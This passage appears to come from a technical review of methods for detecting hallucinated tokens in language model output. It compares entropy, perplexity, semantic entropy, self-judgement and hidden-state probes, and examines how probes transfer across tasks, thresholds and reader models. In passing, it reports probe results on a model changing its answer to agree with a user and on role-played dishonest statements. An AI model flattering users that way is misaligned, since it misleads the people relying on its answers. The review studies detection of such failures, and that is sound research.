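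Focus is clearly the best of the five, but some of its lead comes from ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which are easy to get right in this dataset. It has many false alarms on named entities, the tokens a fabrication detector most needs to get right. Yeh and colleagues show it highlighting "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", though both are accurate. Names are often improbable because there are so many of them.

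Position in the sentence also makes likelihood a less reliable signal of hallucination. About 9% of the first six words in a sentence are hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Yet likelihood tends to be lowest for the opening words, where a sentence could go in many directions, and to rise towards the end, where grammar and the preceding words leave fewer options.

A similar pattern occurs within a single fabrication. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a result by Snel and Oh on RAGTruth, the hand-labelled collection of answers based on documents. Entropy identified the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUC of nearly 0.8, but its performance on later tokens was close to chance. For example, once a model has written "Black" as the start of a phone's name, "Berry" is almost certain to follow, even if the phone was not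 a BlackBerry.

This is one reason entropy does better in Obeso and colleagues' tests than in HalluEntity. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores across an entity, so the confident later tokens dilute the uncertain first one, while Obeso and colleagues use span-max, which keeps the highest score. They also test only spans that can be checked, and use probabilities from the model that wrote the text. GPT-3.5 wrote the HalluEntity biographies, so Llama 3 8B's probabilities measure how likely the text is under Llama, not how uncertain GPT-3.5 was when generating it.

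### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared all three uncertainty measures with their probes on LongFact, LongFact++ and HealthBench, which they did not use for training. The table gives AUCs:

| Generator | Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongFact | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
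| Llama-3.1-8B | LongFact++ | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.708 | 0.868 | 0.904 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact++ | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.676 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | HealthBench | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |

The linear probe beats the best uncertainty measure in every row, by 0.09 to 0.23. On the larger model's LongFact answers, at a 10% false positive rate, token entropy detects 30% of the fabrications, semantic entropy 39%, the linear probe 65% and the LoRA probe 72%. On HealthBench, token entropy and semantic entropy each detect about a quarter, and the LoRA probe detects 71%.

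Semantic entropy has a lower AUC than token entropy in five of the six rows, even though it requires ten extra samples per entity. The problem may be how the method was adapted to long text rather than the method itself, because the continuations can differ in many ways unrelated to the entity.

### Short answers and mathematics

The probes' lead is smaller when each response contains a single answer:

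| Generator | Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, token entropy scores 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the errors and the probe 76%. Entropy also needs no labelled answers, while the probe was trained on thousands. The likely reason entropy does better is that a short answer leaves little room for different wording, so when the next token must be a name, uncertainty about the token mostly reflects uncertainty about the fact.

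The trivia set also suits uncertainty measures, because it contains only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Five right answers agree with each other, so their semantic entropy should be close to zero. Semantic entropy can then fail mainly on questions where the model keeps repeating the same error.

This allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. Suppose every correct answer has a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and so does a share f of the wrong ones. A tie counts as half in the AUC, so

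AUC = 1 − f/2

The measured AUCs of 0.910 and 0.810 imply that f is about 18% for the 8B model and 38% for the 70B model. The larger model would then be about twice as likely to repeat the same wrong answer. The assumption oversimplifies, since some correct answers will have a semantic entropy above zero, but the estimate is consistent with the drop in token entropy's AUC from 0.938 for the 8B model to 0.842 for the 70B model. The linear probe's AUC rose from 0.918 to 0.948 between the same models. If larger models tend to make more confident errors, probes should become more useful as models grow, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

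In mathematics, semantic entropy does slightly better than the linear probe on the 8B model, though the probe scores within 0.01 of it without any training on mathematics. Semantic entropy has the advantage of comparing only the final answers of ten complete solutions, while the token-level methods, including the probe, take the highest score anywhere in one solution.

### Asking the model

A user without access to hidden states or probabilities can still ask the model whether what it wrote is true. Obeso and colleagues tested this with a follow-up question that quoted a sentence from the model's answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination, "Yes" or "No". They chose the wording after trying many alternatives, and asked about sentences because models did much worse on single entities. They also made the task easier by leaving out sentences that mixed supported and fabricated entities.

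When the models judged their own answers, their AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long text. Llama-3.3-70B did considerably better than Llama-3.1-8B, so newer and larger models may well do better still. Both models scored far below the probes on long text, although the comparison is not exact because the probe results above are for entities rather than sentences.

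Obeso and colleagues then used LoRA adapters and the same annotations to fine-tune the models to answer the question correctly, but this improved them only marginally. Like the probes, the fine-tuned models had access to hidden states, labelled examples and adapters, so labels and adapters alone don't explain why the probes work so well. The format of the task may explain some of the difference, because a fine-tuned model gets one yes-or-no label for each sentence and has to judge the sentence after it has been written, while a probe gets a label for every token. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to fine-tuning, such as training the model to reason before it answers, might have done better.

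### A trained probe against untrained baselines

The comparison with entropy and perplexity is less fair. The probes learned from about 25,000 labelled samples and these baselines used none, so only the probes could score better by learning the annotator's habits.

Training a classifier on entropy alone would change little. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so turning entropy into a probability with a steadily rising curve leaves AUC unchanged. Training could help if the classifier had more information, such as the probabilities of the leading candidates, how they changed over the last few tokens, or whether the token belongs to a date. The type of token matters because an entropy of 1.4 is a much stronger sign of hallucination at a year than at an adjective.

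Output probabilities contain more information than entropy suggests. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state h (after rescaling) and a fixed list of weights u for each token. For any two tokens v and w,

ln P(v) − ln P(w) = (u_v − u_w)·h

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the hidden state, which is what a linear probe computes. The complete list of probabilities, over 100,000 of them for a Llama 3 model, therefore contains much of the information in the last hidden state. Entropy reduces that list to one number. A probe on a middle layer can read information that the last layer has dropped, but some of the apparent advantage of hidden states may come only from using thousands of numbers instead of one.

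In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a baseline on the combined output-side information available when a model answers, then measured how much adding hidden states improved it on the same data. The AUC rose by only about 0.004 in open-ended generation. It rose by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a one-letter response provides fewer output signals. They conclude that a hidden-state probe can do well on its own and still add little to a strong baseline.

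Their result concerns errors in whole answers, so it doesn't show that the gap on long text would shrink as much. In Obeso and colleagues' LongFact results for Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe leads token entropy by 0.155. To close that gap, an output-side classifier would have to be very good and able to tell apart the forty or fifty entities in a single answer. Obeso and colleagues did not train such a classifier. Until someone trains one on their labels, the 0.155 is best read as the probe's lead over plain entropy, not over everything the output probabilities contain.

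*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for probes. Its best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On HaluEval's questions, every probe scored at least 0.997, while the sampling methods scored close to 0.5.

Such extreme results point to a problem with the benchmark. HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and a wrong one that ChatGPT wrote to sound plausible. If a sampling method scores the question by how much the model's own answers vary, both answers get the same score, so the AUC is always 0.5. The probe can learn any difference in style between the two kinds of answer, much like the probes that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on inserted errors. The gap between the probe and the sampling method is therefore little evidence of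 how well either detects a model's own fabrications.

A probe could still be useful for its timing even if it adds little accuracy. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Roy and colleagues compare probes with average confidence and average entropy across seven models. They conclude that a probe's only unique advantage is that it gives a score before the model has written anything. Their two baselines need a finished response because they average over all of its tokens. The entropy of the first token would be available just as early, but many answers begin with a word like "The", whose entropy reveals little about what follows.

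### Better use of the probabilities

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tries to get more out of the output probabilities without reading hidden states. It uses the whole distribution of token entropies in an answer instead of just the average. Suppose one ten-token answer has an entropy of 0.3 at every token, and another has 0 at nine tokens and 3.0 at the tenth. Both average 0.3, but only the second has a token where the probability was spread over many options. The paper's Calibrated Entropy Score combines the mean with the maximum and compares them with a reference distribution, so that scores from different models and tasks are on the same scale. It needs one pass through the model and, according to its developers at JPMorganChase, performs about as well as methods that draw many samples.

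In *HALT* (2026), Shapiro and colleagues record the log-probabilities of 20 tokens at each step, the chosen one and its most likely alternatives. From these they compute features such as the chosen token's rank, the entropy among the alternatives, and how abruptly the top candidates become closer or further apart in probability from one token to the next. A recurrent network processes the features in order. Some companies provide these log-probabilities for closed models, so this kind of detector can work where a probe can't. However, it classifies the response as a whole and doesn't show which detail is wrong.

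### What sampling costs

Token entropy takes as little computation as a linear probe, so the probe saves computation only compared with methods that sample. For an answer with 50 entities, Obeso and colleagues' procedure for computing semantic entropy draws 500 continuations and has GPT-4.1 compare up to 2,250 pairs of them, each in both directions.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. They trained lightweight probes that use the hidden states from a single long response, and compared them with other detectors on open-weight models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probes were about as accurate as methods that draw many samples, with up to 100 times less computation. This is evidence that the approach works on models much larger than those Obeso and colleagues tested, which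 had up to 70 billion parameters.

Matching a multi-sample method isn't always hard, though. Token entropy did so in Obeso and colleagues' long-text results, and the Calibrated Entropy Score reportedly does so too, without access to hidden states. On long text, the probes' lead over measures that need little compute is therefore stronger evidence for them than their parity with multi-sample methods.

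In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. They computed the entropy for each training question by sampling several answers, but the trained probe needs no sampling. Training doesn't require checking whether the answers are true, because the target is disagreement among the model's own answers. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness.

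However, the probe inherits the weaknesses of its target. If a model repeats the same wrong year in every sample, the training label does not flag the error. Obeso and colleagues say that such probes are competitive with actual sampling but somewhat less accurate.

### Combining several signals

Since the measures fail in different places, it makes sense to combine them. For question answering, *HaluNet* (2025) feeds each token's log-likelihood, entropy and hidden state into one network. Its premise is that no single signal is enough, because an answer can be fluent and confident without factual support, and averaging can hide uncertainty concentrated in a few tokens.

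Itkin's detector combines signals that don't require access to the generator. It computes 33 numbers for each token of a RAGTruth response. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source document. Seven come from a model that estimates whether the document supports the sentence. The other six measure how unexpected the token is given TinyLlama's predictions. A bidirectional recurrent network then scores every token.

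The detector averaged an AUC of 0.840 over ten training runs, compared with 0.730 for logistic regression on the same 33 numbers. Most of the gain came from reading the tokens in order. In RAGTruth, a token has a 90% chance of being hallucinated if the previous token was hallucinated, but only a 0.6% chance if the previous token was supported, so clear evidence of hallucination at one token is also strong evidence about its neighbours. Adding more signals helped far less. The recurrent network reached 0.832 with the text features alone, and the other two groups of signals raised it only to 0.845 in the same run.

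Itkin also ran his recurrent network on features from Lookback Lens, a detector that measures how much of the model's attention goes to the source document and how much to the text it has generated. The original version, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.73 on responses from open models. With the recurrent network, the same features reached 0.838, about the same as the detector without internal access. This again suggests that much of an apparent difference between signals can come from using a more capable classifier.

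A sequence model helped much less with hidden states in Gupta and Buscaldi's experiments. Hidden states already contain information from earlier tokens, whereas features such as word overlap mostly describe each token on its own, so a sequence model can add more to them. Ridder and colleagues' RAGognizer, which reads hidden states, also scored higher than Itkin's detector on RAGTruth's questions. The two results cover different parts of the dataset, but they don't rule out that access to hidden states helps.

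Itkin's approach also depends on a source document for many of its features. A model writing from memory has no such document, so two of the three feature groups would lose most of their value. That would leave the surprisal of a small model, which is similar to the measures that performed poorly in HalluEntity.

### What a flag is worth

The practical value of these differences depends on how many fabrications a text contains. Take a long answer with 50 entities, 10 of them fabricated, and a detector set to a 10% false positive rate. It will wrongly flag 4 of the 40 true entities, whichever method it uses. With 5 fabrications it will wrongly flag 4 or 5 of the 45 true ones. The recall figures for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact then give these averages:

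| Method | 10 fabricated: correct flags | False flags | 5 fabricated: correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Linear probe | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| LoRA probe | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

If 10 of the 50 entities are fabricated, a reader who checks every flag from the LoRA probe will look up about 11 entities and find 7 of the fabrications. With token entropy, the reader will look up 7 entities and find 3 fabrications. If only 5 entities are fabricated, every method produces more false flags than correct ones.

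Correct and false flags are equally common when the fabrication rate is 0.1/(0.1 + r), where r is the recall at a 10% false positive rate. This fabrication rate is 12% for the LoRA probe, 13% for the linear probe and 25% for token entropy. Below these rates, an operator would have to raise the threshold and accept a lower recall to keep most flags correct.

If a probe's recall and false positive rate stay the same, a smaller share of its flags will be correct as models hallucinate less. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact. At that rate, only about 7% of the LoRA probe's flags would be correct, assuming the rate applies to entities.

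## Transfer to other subjects, lengths and tasks

Most of the results so far come from tests on text similar to the probe's training data. In practice, a probe will also be used on one-line answers, medical advice, calculations and summaries, and labelling each kind of text from scratch would be expensive. The cleanest test of whether a probe transfers uses the same model to write the text and supply the hidden states, so that only the kind of text changes.

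### Long and short answers

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, so training a probe only on short answers would save most of the labeling work if the probe also worked on long text. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either long LongFact answers or short trivia answers, varied the number of training examples, and tested all of them on both kinds of text. The probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUC of the short-answer probes when tested on short answers. The probes trained on short answers improved on long text with more data, but stayed about 0.10 AUC below the long-text probes at every training size.

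The difference between the two gaps is partly a matter of scale. The linear probe trained on a mixture of both kinds of text puts about 8% of the trivia pairs and 15% of the LongFact pairs in the wrong order. From there, a loss of 0.05 would raise the error on trivia to 13%, and a loss of 0.10 would raise the error on long text to 25%, both relative increases of 60 to 70%. But the loss on short answers is at most 0.05, so some asymmetry probably remains.

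A likely reason is that a short answer contains only one fact, so a probe can do well by learning which questions are hard for the model. This works especially well on this trivia set, where the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and a probe that recognised hard questions perfectly would have an AUC of 1. Question difficulty helps much less on long text. Suppose half of the answers are on hard topics, with 40% of their entities fabricated, and half are on easy topics, with 10% fabricated. A probe that recognised hard topics perfectly, but gave every entity in an answer the same score, would have an AUC of 0.70. A probe trained on long text has to tell apart the entities within one answer, and what it learns still applies when an answer contains only one entity.

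*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two signals that suggest a related reason. The question-anchored signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and mostly appears when the subject is within the model's knowledge. The answer-anchored signal comes from the generated text itself and is more common with obscure entities. Long answers tend to mix well-known facts with obscure details, so a probe for long text may need both signals, while a probe trained on trivia might work with only one.

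The labels also differ, because Claude labeled only the long text. A probe trained on Claude's labels can learn its labeling habits, which helps on the long-text test but not on the short-text one. To test the difficulty explanation, one could train a probe on trivia questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, so that the probe can't predict the label from the question alone.

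### Medical questions and mathematics

Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes on HealthBench's medical questions, yet the probes for both Llama models do as well on them as on LongFact. HealthBench is fairly similar to the training data, though, because the LongFact++ prompts already include medical topics. Claude also labelled both sets in the same way, so any habits the probe picked up from Claude would raise its score on HealthBench too. The researchers removed refusals, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts from HealthBench, which left about 2,000 of the 5,000 samples for each model. The study therefore does not test other languages. PsiloQA, which has labelled answers in 14 languages, could be used to test them.

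Mathematics is a bigger change, because a solution has few names or citations to check. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, the 70B model's linear probe reached 0.864 and its LoRA probe 0.875. Obeso and colleagues see this as a sign that the probes may detect kinds of errors they weren't trained to find. But each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token, so the length of the solutions and the difficulty of the problems may account for part of these results. Perplexity, scored the same way, reached 0.780 with no training.

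Mrykhin and Malykh found far less transfer. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025, trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third. The table gives AUCs for a linear probe and for their own method, which adds trained vectors to the model's input:

| Test dataset | Linear probe | With added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
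| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The contrast with Obeso and colleagues suggests that the form of an answer may matter more than its subject. HealthBench and MedQA are both medical, but HealthBench asks for long answers full of checkable details, which resemble the probe's training text, while MedQA asks for one choice from a list. The studies also differ in the model used and in where the probe reads the hidden states, so this is only a plausible explanation. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that estimate a model's confidence. These probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics.

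Probes lose less performance when the change is smaller. *HACK* (2025) reports that linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 5% when the trivia dataset stayed the same and only the prompt setting changed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a model with its thinking mode on and off. The AUC of a probe for errors differed by no more than 0.004 between the two modes, although in thinking mode the model wrote about five times as much text and its accuracy on unaltered problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. This result is encouraging for reasoning traces, but the probe was detecting mistakes in solving problems, and an invented name or date in a trace may be harder to detect.

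### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A detector in use has to apply a threshold chosen in advance. Neither AUC nor recall at 10% false positives shows whether that threshold still works on a new subject, length or task. AUC doesn't use a threshold, and to measure recall at 10% false positives, the evaluator sets a new threshold from each test set's labels.

Before the sigmoid, a linear probe computes w·h + b. If every hidden state in a new kind of text differs from the old ones by the same vector d, every score changes by w·d. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUC, but a fixed threshold now falls in a different place. Suppose the scores of supported entities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, those of fabricated entities one with a mean of 1.8, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 1.28, which flags 10% of the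 supported entities:

| New text | AUC | Supported entities flagged | Fabricated entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores as before | 0.90 | 10% | 70% |
| All scores higher by 1 | 0.90 | 39% | 94% |
| All scores lower by 1 | 0.90 | 1% | 32% |

If 100 of 1,000 entities were fabricated, the upward shift would raise the number of false flags from 90 to about 350. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes for compliance rather than hallucination. Their AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943 between domains, but a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate produced rates of 26% to 31% in the worst cases.

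Combining several kinds of text in one test can also hide the problem. In the example, an equal mixture of text with the old scores and text with the higher scores gives an AUC of 0.87, which looks like a minor loss. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes the same point about language models used as judges. Several seemed reasonably well calibrated across all domains combined, which can conceal large errors within single domains.

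Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained on plain true and false statements carried over to exam and trivia questions. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt generally made the probes more accurate, but improved calibration for only one type of probe, and only on trivia.

An operator can easily correct a shifted threshold by labeling a sample of the new text and choosing the threshold that flags 10% of its supported entities. With 200 supported entities, each from a different answer, the resulting false positive rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

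### When the direction changes

A new threshold doesn't help if fabricated and true details differ along a different direction in the hidden states from the one the probe learned. Orgad and colleagues tested for this in Mistral 7B by training probes on each of ten datasets and testing them on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but few beat a baseline that takes the model's lowest output score among the answer's tokens. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as between datasets that require recalling facts (trivia and film roles, for example) or between those that require common sense. This fits the good results on HealthBench, where the model also has to recall facts. Orgad and colleagues also found an asymmetric transfer from trivia to mathematics that they couldn't explain.

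Their measure makes transfer look better than it is, because for each pair of datasets they reported the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC. A probe with an AUC of 0.28, which ranks answers the wrong way round, would appear as 0.72, but nobody could know to reverse its scores without labels from the new task. The rule also inflates chance results. If AUCs varied randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reported values would average 0.58.

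A probe trained on one dataset may transfer poorly even if some direction in the hidden states separates true from false on many datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training on more varied data. A probe for Llama 2 7B trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. Training on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task raised that average to 69%, even though none of the eight belonged to a kind of task in the training data. A simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average hidden states for true and false examples, reached 70%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

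Liu and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a wrong direction may not fully explain the fall to 54%. If every answer in a balanced new dataset landed on the same side of the threshold, accuracy would be 50%, however well the probe ranked the answers.

Liu and colleagues took wrong answers from multiple-choice options, altered details in correct texts, or had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 invent errors, instead of using wrong answers written by the model being probed. A probe could therefore learn to recognise how the errors were made. The results on XSum, a set of news summaries, hint at this. Accuracy was 64% after training on other kinds of task and 66% after adding a second summary dataset, but 90% after adding XSum's own training examples.

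Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, computed a direction for each dataset by subtracting the average hidden state of factual answers from that of hallucinated ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with about 0.12 for directions from different datasets. Even with 500 labelled examples from a new dataset, probes for Mistral 7B averaged an AUC of only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

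Lee and colleagues argue that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a source of wrong answers, so differences in how people built the datasets could produce the same pattern. A small test in the same paper adds to this doubt. On Qwen2.5 7B, the direction learned from ready-made true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions scored only 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself. The directions for ready-made and generated answers were almost at right angles, even though the dataset and the model were the same.

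A low cosine doesn't always mean poor transfer, however. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which hidden states hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the comparison by the variation in the test data:

weighted cosine = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and suppose the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Both probes then rank texts almost entirely by the first number, because it varies far more. The weighted cosine is accordingly 0.998, while the ordinary cosine is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the probes rank texts in nearly opposite orders. On Llama-3.3-70B,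 the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine can't replace labelling, because computing it requires a probe already trained on labelled data from the new dataset.

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly on statements made after an instruction to play a dishonest person, where Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on those role-play statements scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. One probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset. Ying and colleagues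 conclude that both general and narrow directions exist, and that a probe trained on one dataset may pick up a mixture of them. Like the results of Liu and colleagues, these findings favour varied training data over more data of one kind.

A probe's score on its own dataset is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests probes that read a small selection of neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The probe trained on biomedical questions from BioASQ had an AUC of 0.969 on that dataset but only 0.626 and 0.646 on two sets of general questions, one of trivia and the other NQ-Open. The probe trained on trivia scored 0.868 on BioASQ, and the one trained on NQ-Open scored higher on BioASQ (0.809) than on its own data (0.702). BioASQ therefore seems to be an easy test set but a poor training set, and a high AUC on a new dataset may partly reflect how easy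 that dataset is. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a larger average loss for detectors of this kind. Over six domains, AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains.

### When the labels change

A probe's measured accuracy can also fall because the new task defines hallucination differently. Suppose a model summarises a company report and adds the correct founding year, which the report doesn't mention. A probe trained to detect false claims about the world should give the year a low hallucination score, but a dataset whose labels depend on whether the source supports each claim will mark it as a hallucination.

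If half of the details labelled as hallucinated are true, and the probe scores them like any other true detail, the formula for label errors gives a measured AUC of 0.70 for a probe whose real AUC is 0.90. In Ridder and colleagues' comparison, the LoRA probe trained on world facts scored about 0.70 on RAGTruth's questions, although differences in model and training data may also explain the result. AUC also falls when the direction changes, so a lower AUC alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

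Probes can also transfer poorly between datasets that define hallucination in broadly the same way. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports results for probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval, both of which define hallucinations relative to a supplied source. The probes read the text through separate observer models. Depending on the observer, AUC was 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue, and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weak dialogue results. It does contain summaries, but the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. On questions, probes using three of the four observers scored higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, perhaps because HaluEval's wrong answers, which ChatGPT was instructed to write, are easier to spot.

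Even for the same texts and task, the method of labelling can change the result. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a small verifier model decided most of the labels for SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries. A rule based on word overlap agreed with the final labels on only 32.5% of the items, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. A detector that scores well on one set of labels could easily score badly on the other. Labelling one sample of the new text under both the old and the new rules would separate the effect of the labels from that of the probe, because any loss that remains under the old rules must come from the probe.

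## Using one model to read another model's text

Anyone without access to a closed model's hidden states has to run its answers through an open-weight reader model to probe them. The probe then uses the hidden states of a model that did not generate them.

### Scoring text from a closed model

A program first splits the question and answer into the reader's tokens, since each model family divides text differently. The reader then processes both in one forward pass, without generating anything. At each position it takes in the next token of the existing answer, even if it would have generated a different one. The probe scores the hidden state of every answer token at the layer chosen for the probe, just as it would for text the reader had generated.

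The last step maps the scores back to character positions in the original answer. Here is an invented example for the end of "She moved to Geneva in 1962":

| Reader's token | Geneva | in | 196 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 14–19 | 21–22 | 24–26 | 27 |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The year runs from character 24 to character 27, so its span-max score is 0.81. Another reader might split the year into "19" and "62", but the character positions would stay the same. Using character positions also lets a reader learn from labels made for another model's text. Min and colleagues count a token as part of a marked fragment if the two overlap by at least one character.

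If the reader is the same model as the generator and receives the same tokens, the second pass reproduces the hidden states from the first, apart from rounding errors. Any information lost when a different model reads the text is therefore due to the change of model, not to reading the text after it was generated.

### What a separate reader misses and costs

When a model fails to recall a fact and guesses, its hidden states may contain traces of that failure. The hidden states of a second model reading the finished text can reflect only how that model processes the text. If the first model is closed, the second model also lacks anything the company keeps from users, which may include the system prompt and the reasoning before the answer. For example, a correct figure that the closed model found by web search can look like a guess to a second model without the search results.

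A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so an 8-billion-parameter reader next to a 70-billion-parameter generator adds about 11% to the computation. The reader's weights alone take about 16 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, and methods that store many layers need more. Gupta and Buscaldi, whose classifiers read ten sets of activations per token, report that GPU memory demands currently limit their method to checking finished text.

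A simple probe on the reader model can still score text as it arrives. Many closed models stream their answers in pieces, and the reader model can process each piece while keeping its earlier computations in memory. The score comes slightly later than it would from a probe on the generator, and the reader model may need the next piece before it can determine where a token ends.

The reading model can also be used without a probe. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests computing how improbable a closed model's text is under a smaller open model, as a proxy for the closed model's uncertainty. This requires no labels, but such scores did little better than chance when Llama 3 8B read the GPT-3.5 biographies in *HalluEntity*. The main reason to use a separate reading model is therefore to train a detector on it.

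### Five readers and five generators

Obeso and colleagues tested how much worse a probe performs when another model wrote the text. They trained a LoRA probe for each of their five models on that model's own labelled answers, then ran every probe on all five models' answers to the same test prompts. The main probes for the two Llama models were trained on text from all five models, so this experiment is a stricter test of transfer.

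When one model read another model's text, the probes' AUCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those obtained when the same model generated and read the text. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that are common to different models.

The size of both models mattered. Probes on larger readers did better whichever model had written the text, so the probe on Llama-3.3-70B should find Llama-3.1-8B's fabrications more reliably than the smaller model's own probe does. An operator of a small open model could therefore detect fabrications more accurately by using a larger model as the reader. For a large closed model, the reader will probably be the smaller of the two, so this advantage is usually reversed.

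Some of the advantage of larger readers may come from the probes. Obeso and colleagues used the same LoRA settings for every model, so larger models got more adapter weights. Llama-3.3-70B has hidden states twice as long as those of Llama-3.1-8B and about two and a half times as many layers below the probe, so its adapters have roughly five times as many weights. The amount of training data may also have differed, since the two Llama models had four times as many labelled long answers as the other three. A grid of linear probes trained on equal amounts of data would be a cleaner test of reader size. It would also show whether transfer between models works without adapters, which the published grid does not settle.

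All five probes did better on text from smaller generators than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model writes correct details that a smaller reader lacks the knowledge to verify. This can't fully explain the pattern, because the probe on Llama-3.3-70B also did worse on that model's own text than on text from smaller models, even though the model has all the knowledge that went into its own text. Larger models may make subtler errors, or write about more obscure details, which Claude is more likely to mislabel.

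In a second experiment, a probe on Mistral Small 24B learned from either Mistral's own labelled answers or Llama-3.1-8B's, and the AUCs differed by less than 0.02. Someone using a newer reader can therefore train its probe on the published answers instead of paying for new labels. However, the generators in both experiments were all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and their answers to these prompts are probably more similar to each other than to those of a current closed model.

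### Checking text against a source

Several researchers have tested separate models as readers on a different task, where the text must agree with a document in the prompt. The reader needs less knowledge of its own here because it can compare the text with that document.

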